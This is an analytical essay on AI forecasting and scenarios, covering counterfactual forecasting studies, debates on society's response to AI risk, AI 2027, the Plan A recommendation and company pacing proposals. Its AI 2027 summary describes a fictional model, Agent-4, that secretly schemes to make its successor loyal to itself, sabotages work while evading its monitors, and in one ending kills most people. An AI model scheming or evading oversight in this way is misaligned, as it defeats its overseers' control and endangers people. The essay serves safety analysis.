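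Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021), in *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, were more positive. They wrote that research in simulated worlds had reinforced the earlier finding that top forecasters can give well-calibrated probabilities, but they gave no figures. Their own study had a more modest aim because it dealt with real history. They interviewed 15 experts on China, sorted expert opinion into four schools, and estimated what each school believed about five possible futures. They then imagined four changes to the past and worked out how far each school's forecasts should move.

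Imagining different US policies in the past hardly changed the forecasts. If the United States had pressed Taiwan harder to prepare its defences, a step the most worried school strongly favours, that school's estimated chance of China lashing out militarily within ten years would have fallen from 39% to 32%. Without the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the estimated chance of an attempt to seize Taiwan fell by only three percentage points. Scoblic and colleagues suggest that experts may be arguing over events that weren't turning points. That would matter a great deal to anyone deciding where to act, but the numbers are the researchers' own estimates of what experts believe, so they are only indirect evidence about China.

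In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) ran a similar test on AI models. They gave the models a written report on the state, at turn 60, of a game of Freeciv, in which computer-run civilisations build cities and fight. The models then predicted events between turns 90 and 270. Yes-or-no questions were scored by the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so a perfect forecaster scores 0 and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Nine models, most of them from 2025, averaged 0.205 at turn 90 and 0.264 at turn 270. At the longest range, they did worse than if they had always answered 50%, even though the game is much simpler than the real world.

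Those were projections of undisturbed games. For the counterfactual questions, Lee and colleagues copied the saved game, switched one civilisation's government to a republic or gave it 500 gold, and played on. All nine models forecast the altered game better on average when they knew about the change, with scores improving by 0.013 to 0.062. In a separate run, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.169 with no condition, 0.165 with a meaningless condition and 0.360 when told of the new government. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was reacting to the change and not just to the word "if". It evidently reacted badly, since 0.360 is much worse than the score for answering 50%.

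Ten people also answered 24 questions about the undisturbed games. Their combined answers did about as well as giving every option equal probability (0.154 against 0.152, where lower is better), but ten people are too few to support a firm conclusion. For an actor whose warnings might change what happens, a larger limitation is that Freeciv's civilisations follow fixed rules and do not receive the forecasts.

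### Whether anyone will respond to AI

People who project a disaster from AI have to decide how much governments and the public will react before it happens. Barnett (2023), in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, thought many of them had decided this without noticing. Their stories assumed an "inattentive humanity" that would ignore the danger unless their own small community stepped in. In one such story, by the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, an AI-designed virus kills about 1,000 people and the public forgets it as quickly as an oil spill. Schubert objected that people understand oil spills, and would react very differently to harm from a strange technology that grew more powerful every year.

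Matthew Barnett thought the events of 2023 had proved Schubert right. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI, Britain had held a summit on AI safety, Congress was holding hearings, and leading scientists had signed a statement that mentioned extinction, all while AI had done little harm. He expected the response to grow because people think ahead and often listen to experts, AI would improve visibly over years, and people naturally don't want to be killed by AI. He estimated a 60–90% chance that the United States would adopt sensible rules before 2035 for detecting deception in the most powerful models. These might involve questioning a model after altering its internal settings, or having a second model check it for lies.

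Barnett concluded that if regulation will come anyway, people worried about AI should spend less effort on making it happen and more on making it good. Legislators often get the details wrong. In 1998 Congress made it illegal to bypass copy protection even for people who infringed no copyright, and critics say the law discouraged research on cryptography. Barnett also wanted more work on problems that society might not solve by default, such as the values of AI systems drifting over the long term.

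Barnett's evidence for what would happen "by default" partly reflects what the community did. He argued from the timing that impressive language models, rather than any special push by activists, had prompted the events of 2023. But the statement on extinction came from the Center for AI Safety, and the open letter he also cites, which called for a pause in AI development, came from the Future of Life Institute. Both organisations belong to the movement whose absence he was trying to imagine. The response has also proved reversible, since President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Barnett's forecast about deception rules runs to the end of 2034, so it remains open.

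Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (called the Singularity Institute until 2013) had argued earlier that year that society's reaction was not the main issue. His list of ten arguments, *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, began with the power of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Schubert thought the list was a good warning but a poor forecast, because nine of the arguments concerned the technology and only one concerned society. To Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who funds work on AI safety, the institute's argument seemed almost more about sociology than computer science, and sociology is hard to predict.

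Bensinger (2023), in *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment*, replied that his pessimism rested on strong claims about AI and computing but needed only weak assumptions about people. One such assumption is that if fifty large companies could use a dangerous AI, at least one would. Another is that humanity doesn't reliably increase its efforts to match the size and strangeness of a problem. He was quite unsure whether the public would panic and impose bans. But he thought even an effective panic might delay superintelligence by 5 years, or 20 with great luck, and he expected a catastrophe whether it came in 2035 or 2055.

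Schubert replied that nobody should be confident AI will bring ruin, because that depends on how society responds, which nobody knows. Bensinger agreed that this uncertainty was one of his main reasons for hope, but thought preventing ruin would take a response so unlike anything in history that he could still bet against it.

Both can be right about the logic. Suppose, for example, that weak, moderate and strong responses are equally likely.

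| Response | Risk if AI is very hard to make safe | Risk if it is moderately hard |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 95% | 90% |
| Moderate | 90% | 50% |
| Strong | 80% | 10% |
| Average | 88% | 50% |

The uncertainty about society is the same in both columns, but it makes the outcome uncertain only in the right-hand one. Schubert's argument therefore also depends on the technological claim that a response within the plausible range would work. Barnett accepted this, and granted that aggressive regulation might barely reduce the chance of extinction if the technical problem was hard enough. But he saw no strong evidence that it was, and expected any such evidence to accumulate in time for regulators to adapt.

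Barnett rejects those of Schubert's five conditions for sleepwalking that concern noticing the danger, because he expects AI to advance slowly and visibly enough for voters to care. Bensinger can accept this, since his case depends on the technical problem being harder than people expect and on nobody being able to stop every company and country from building the technology. More public alarm does little to solve the technical problem, and Barnett expects much of it to come without help. On either view, someone choosing where to work would do better to look for a test that reliably catches a deceptive model. Regulators would need such a test, and public concern alone won't produce it.

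## AI scenarios and plans, 2025 to 2026

Yudkowsky put his projection and his plan in one document and used the label "CRNS" for dates in both. The AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published its projection and its plan separately. In April 2025 it described what its members expected to happen, and in July 2026 it described the course they recommend.

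### The expected course

Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, follow a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it uses AI to speed up AI research. They wrote one period, then the next, until they reached an ending, and then threw the draft away and did it again. About 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people helped them with the details. The main steps are:

1. In early 2026 a model called Agent-1 lets OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50% faster than its researchers could alone.
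2. China starts merging its AI companies' research in mid-2026. In February 2027 its spies steal Agent-2.
3. In March 2027 Agent-3 programs better than any person. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, but its algorithms improve only four times as fast, because other parts of research hold it back.
4. By September Agent-4 does AI research better than any person, and OpenBrain makes a year's algorithmic progress every week.
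5. Agent-4's goals differ from those its makers tried to give it, and it secretly plans to make its successor loyal to itself. Its monitors find signs of sabotage but no proof.
6. In October somebody leaks the evidence. A committee of company leaders and officials must decide whether to stop using Agent-4, with a Chinese rival two months behind.

In one ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain races on and superintelligence arrives in December 2027. In the other, the company shuts down Agent-4. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, one ending is human extinction and the other is an irreversible concentration of power.

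AI 2027 is a forecast, since it includes everyone's reactions. Its two endings share the same history up to a committee's decision, so the difference between them partly reflects how much that decision matters. It also reflects later good choices, because the first ending was written as the most plausible continuation and the second as the one most likely to keep people in control.

A scenario as detailed as AI 2027 is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If ten independent details each have an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says its authors accepted this in order to make specific claims that people could examine.

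### The recommended course

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* introduces Plan A as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In this second scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without decisive government action, but the United States and China act and delay it until 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the world was on track for a "really scary status quo".

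Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the first scenario, explains the second in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The authors assume that America makes only good decisions, while every other country follows its own interests and cheats if that pays. The plan runs as follows:

1. In the late 2020s an alarmed US president proposes joint rules to China. China agrees, partly because it is losing the race and would gain from a tie.
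2. The two governments take control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies design and make, and trace the existing ones. The authors expect them to find 98.5%.
3. They move the chips to data centres that each side's inspectors can audit.
4. From the early 2030s they raise a shared limit on AI's abilities.
5. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the most brilliant people. They keep these AIs under heavy guard and use them to work out how to make stronger ones safe.
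6. Around 2040, once they are confident in the results, they give AI the final say over things like nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows.

Countries would also let one another see all their AI research, a rule that *Total research transparency would be nice* calls the heart of the plan. This would make cheating easier to notice but would also give any hidden project the latest methods.

The two scenarios differ in who makes the decisive intervention. In *AI 2027*, one company and its overseers choose whether to slow down, and their Chinese rival takes the lead if they pause for more than two months. In Plan A, two governments act earlier, and each can check that the other has slowed down too.

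The scenario changes one actor and lets the rest respond, which is close to the method, but that actor is the US government. The ten years between 2030 and 2040 are the joint effect of two governments. Anyone else's influence depends on how much they can raise the chance that a president makes the offer, which the scenario assumes will happen. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted this assumption, arguing that the plan seems to require American leaders to share the safety community's view of AI by 2028 and leaves out the possibility that they simply take over the AI companies.

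### Why stop at ten years

The plan recommends developing AI as fast as safety allows, on the grounds that waiting is also dangerous. Agreements can collapse. The START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted about thirty years, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely two. China might train a military AI on the 1.5% of its chips that inspectors missed, though by the plan's estimate that AI would take more than a decade to become decisive. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so eventually anyone with a few hidden machines could build something dangerous. The plan weighs these dangers, which Bostrom calls state risks, against the step risk of building superintelligence.

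Suppose that building superintelligence now carries a 50% risk of catastrophe, and that research halves this risk every five years. If the treaty collapses, the race resumes and the risk returns to 50%.

| Planned wait | Total risk if the treaty has a 1% yearly chance of collapse | Total risk if the chance is 4% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 5 years | 26% | 30% |
| 10 years | 16% | 25% |
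| 20 years | 12% | 29% |
| 30 years | 14% | 36% |

Ten years is about right if the treaty is fragile, but twenty is better if it is sturdy. Plan A differs from Plan S, a complete stop, largely on this point. The authors have some sympathy with Plan S. In *Executive summary*, hardlyworking1 quotes them as saying that the choice may depend on how optimistic people are about a US–China deal and how they assess the technical problem.

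### How the dates moved

When *AI 2027* came out, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their medians were somewhat later. A forecast's median can fall after its most likely year if the forecast has a long tail of later dates. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the group complained that several newspapers had compared the old most likely year with new medians, which exaggerated how much the authors had changed their minds.

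The group's median forecasts have moved both earlier and later. The group now forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, mostly because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. The next update moved the dates slightly earlier again.

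That update uses three methods, and the authors prefer the one based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median guesses are that AI now makes programmers twice as fast, that the gain over working unaided doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from mid-2026, so the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028. If the gain doubled every 3.5 months, it would arrive in autumn 2027.

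The other two methods extrapolate company revenue and the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and they admit they may have favoured inputs that fit their existing views, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

The AI Futures Project also discovered that its forecasters had been answering different questions. Its published material implied that the dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, but some forecasters had assumed that no one would. The dates are now based on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible. Leaving out a slowdown makes them a better baseline for Plan A but harder to score, since a late arrival could mean either a bad estimate or a successful intervention.

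### The scenario against events

| Prediction in *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| The leading company's revenue reaches a yearly rate of $18 billion in late 2025 | About $20 billion |
| The same figure reaches $38 billion by September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| The leading US company is 3–9 months ahead of the others | 0–2 months |
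| China starts merging its AI companies' research in mid-2026 | No sign of it |

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By mid-2026 the group estimated 70–90%. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an event that the scenario placed 21 months after its publication would occur after 28 months.

Most other forecasters were further off, nearly always because they expected too little. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the past 18 months. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on political questions, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but they passed that by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median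 forecast for when AI would solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026.

People predicted more accurately when they looked only a year ahead. In a survey scored by Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for a very hard mathematics test was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same forecasters underestimated the result on a hacking test by 20 points.

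So far, though, these scores mostly test the part of the scenario that was easier to predict. Its forecasts up to 2026 largely extend existing trends, and they come with a warning that uncertainty grows substantially after that, when AI is supposed to start transforming its own development. A good fit up to 2026 is therefore only weak evidence about an intelligence explosion in 2027.

AI 2027 was less accurate about how people would react. It had China mobilising in mid-2026, and its largest measured error was expecting the public to pay more attention to AI than a survey showed, though its authors now doubt that the survey was a good measure. Both errors overestimated people's reactions, whereas sleepwalk bias underestimates them.

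### Do the defenders stand still?

In *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected to the scenario's ending because the leading AI gains almost limitless economic and destructive power while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they were. In the race ending, the AI kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases in 2030, although by then medicine can cure ageing. Buterin thought a world with such tools would also have much better air filters and constant testing for new germs. He made similar arguments about hacking and about AI that manipulates people, and wanted individuals to have their own AI to protect them.

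In AI 2027, part of the problem is that the attacker runs the defences. OpenBrain puts Agent-4 in charge of its cybersecurity because nothing else is as good at it, and has only the weaker Agent-3 to monitor it. If governments and hospitals later rely on the same company's AI, better tools won't protect them from that company's mistakes.

That answer depends on one AI being far ahead. If rivals were only weeks behind, defenders could use another company's model that was nearly as good. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a version of this situation, in which two competitors trail OpenBrain by a month. Close competition helps Buterin's defenders as long as the rival models don't share the same faults, which they might because companies train them in similar ways.

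The disagreement changes where people should act. If an attack by a superintelligence always succeeds, people can only usefully act before anyone builds one. If defence can work, then air filters, secure software and independent AI can all help to some degree, and anyone can work on them without a treaty. Buterin was particularly worried by the idea that the only way forward is to help one well-behaved AI project win the race, because nobody else could resist that project if it turned out to be less trustworthy than people hoped.

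### Will AI spread slowly?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people to use those products. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades too, because hospitals, banks and other cautious organisations can't safely hand over important decisions any faster. They expect this to give people time to adapt and stay in control.

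Alexander and the AI Futures Project replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people were already adopting AI unusually fast, even in cautious professions such as medicine. Their original scenario, *AI 2027*, offers a better answer, which is that an intelligence explosion inside one company doesn't require anyone else to adopt the AI. In the scenario, OpenBrain at first keeps Agent-2 unreleased and uses it to do more AI research.

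The evidence up to late 2026 doesn't settle the question. Todd reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, more than the 4% that most forecasters expected, but he sees no large effect yet on employment or economic growth. Hanania argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that the industry was right about how fast AI would improve, and that this makes the lack of disruption more puzzling. Kokotajlo's group would also expect little disruption so far, since most of the upheaval in its scenario comes in 2027.

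A better test is how much AI speeds up AI research itself. In the scenario, a shortage of computing power for experiments already limits this speedup. In September 2027, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at research than any person and thinking about 50 times as fast, yet it improves its algorithms only 50 times faster than people could. If the shortage slows research much more than the scenario assumes, progress inside the laboratories will also be gradual, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

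If AI turns out to be merely a useful technology, Plan A would be a harmful mistake. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten complained that slowing such a technology would make the world worse for no reason, and another wanted more about what happens if self-improvement stalls. Alexander accepts that he would then be wrong about everything, but says that none of it would matter much in such a world. That dismisses the objection too quickly, because delaying ordinary medical progress also causes deaths.

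### "Coming regardless"

AI companies that warn about the dangers of AI have to explain why they build it. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 calls doing so "a calculated bet" and says that if "powerful AI is coming regardless", it is "better to have safety-focused AI developers at the frontier" than to leave the frontier to less careful ones. OpenAI's Charter (2018) similarly said that the company had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

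The baseline here is a world without one company, where the others carry on at the same speed and with the same care. The word "regardless" also leaves out timing, which Bostrom argued matters even for a technology that somebody will eventually build.

The close race supports the companies' case on the narrow question of timing. If the next competitor is at most two months behind, removing the leader today would delay the frontier by at most two months, provided nobody else changes course. But a large company does change what others do. Investors see from its products what is possible, and its rivals may cut safety testing to keep up.

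Suppose a careful company has a 40% chance of building superintelligence before its rivals. Its AI would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a rival's would have a 20% chance. If the company competes, the total risk is 16%. If it withdraws and nothing else changes, the risk is 20%, so it should stay. But it should leave if its withdrawal would relax the race enough to bring the rivals' risk below 16%. If its AI would be only slightly safer than the rivals', say 18% against 20%, staying lowers the total risk by less than a point, and even a small easing of the race would outweigh that.

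In its Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another careful, well-intentioned project and start helping it if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Anthropic's constitution says that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably be developing AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. Its argument is therefore about what one company can change alone, and leaves open what all AI companies could change together.

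### Who would carry on?

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Asking the government makes most sense if the signatories expect rivals to carry on when one company slows down alone. They can accept that AI is "coming regardless" of what their own employer does and still think governments could affect whether or when it comes.

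*Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) describes a model that shows why tools might matter. In the model, firms decide whether to stop or keep racing towards a disaster, without knowing whether their rivals are rational. If they trust one another very little, they always race until the disaster happens. With moderate trust, they might either stop at once or race until the disaster, and both outcomes are stable. The belief that others will keep racing can therefore be self-fulfilling, like the rumour that causes a bank run in Merton's example. With high trust, the chance that two rational firms race forever falls by about three quarters each time the odds that a firm is rational double.

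Clark concludes that a slowdown would need ways to check what companies report. Alexander estimates that the monitoring equipment for Plan A would take one or two years to develop, so work on it now could bring a future agreement forward by that much. But if no government ever wants an agreement, the equipment will have little effect on the race.

In October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. His advice raises the question of whether someone who leaves would be replaced. If one safety researcher resigns, the company will probably hire another, but if most of the careful staff leave together, it can't easily replace them. It might then slow down for lack of staff, or carry on with fewer people to object.

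*AI 2027* illustrates the case for staying at an AI company. Researchers inside OpenBrain assemble the evidence against Agent-4 and argue for stopping it, and an insider takes their memo to the press. If they had all resigned a year earlier, the committee might never have had to decide whether to stop Agent-4. But these researchers also helped build it, and in the race ending their warnings don't stop it.

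Leaving can also have an effect outside the company. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning about human extinction, public attention to the risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. This is weak evidence that resignations draw attention, because it is a single case and other people were also calling for a slowdown that month. A tenth resignation would probably get less attention than the first. An employee's best choice therefore depends on what they do in the job, what they would do outside it and how many colleagues would leave with them.

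Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, took a third position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. He opposes a general pause and proposes laws that would bind every frontier company in the United States. The laws would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

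Like the letter, this plan assumes that the others would overtake any company that waited alone, and that a law could prevent this. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown in September, which suggests that some rivals would accept a shared limit, although agreeing in public is easy. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies would write rules to suit themselves.

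American law doesn't bind Chinese companies, so the plan also depends on how far behind they are. The AI Futures Project put the gap at about seven months in mid-2026. One wait of 60 to 90 days would take less than half that time, but three would take six to nine months. If China kept its pace and the American companies could do nothing useful while they waited, three waits would use up most or all of the lead. In *AI 2027*, where the gap is two months, one wait would do so. A law of this kind can therefore provide a few extra months at a critical moment, but repeated waits would need China's agreement.
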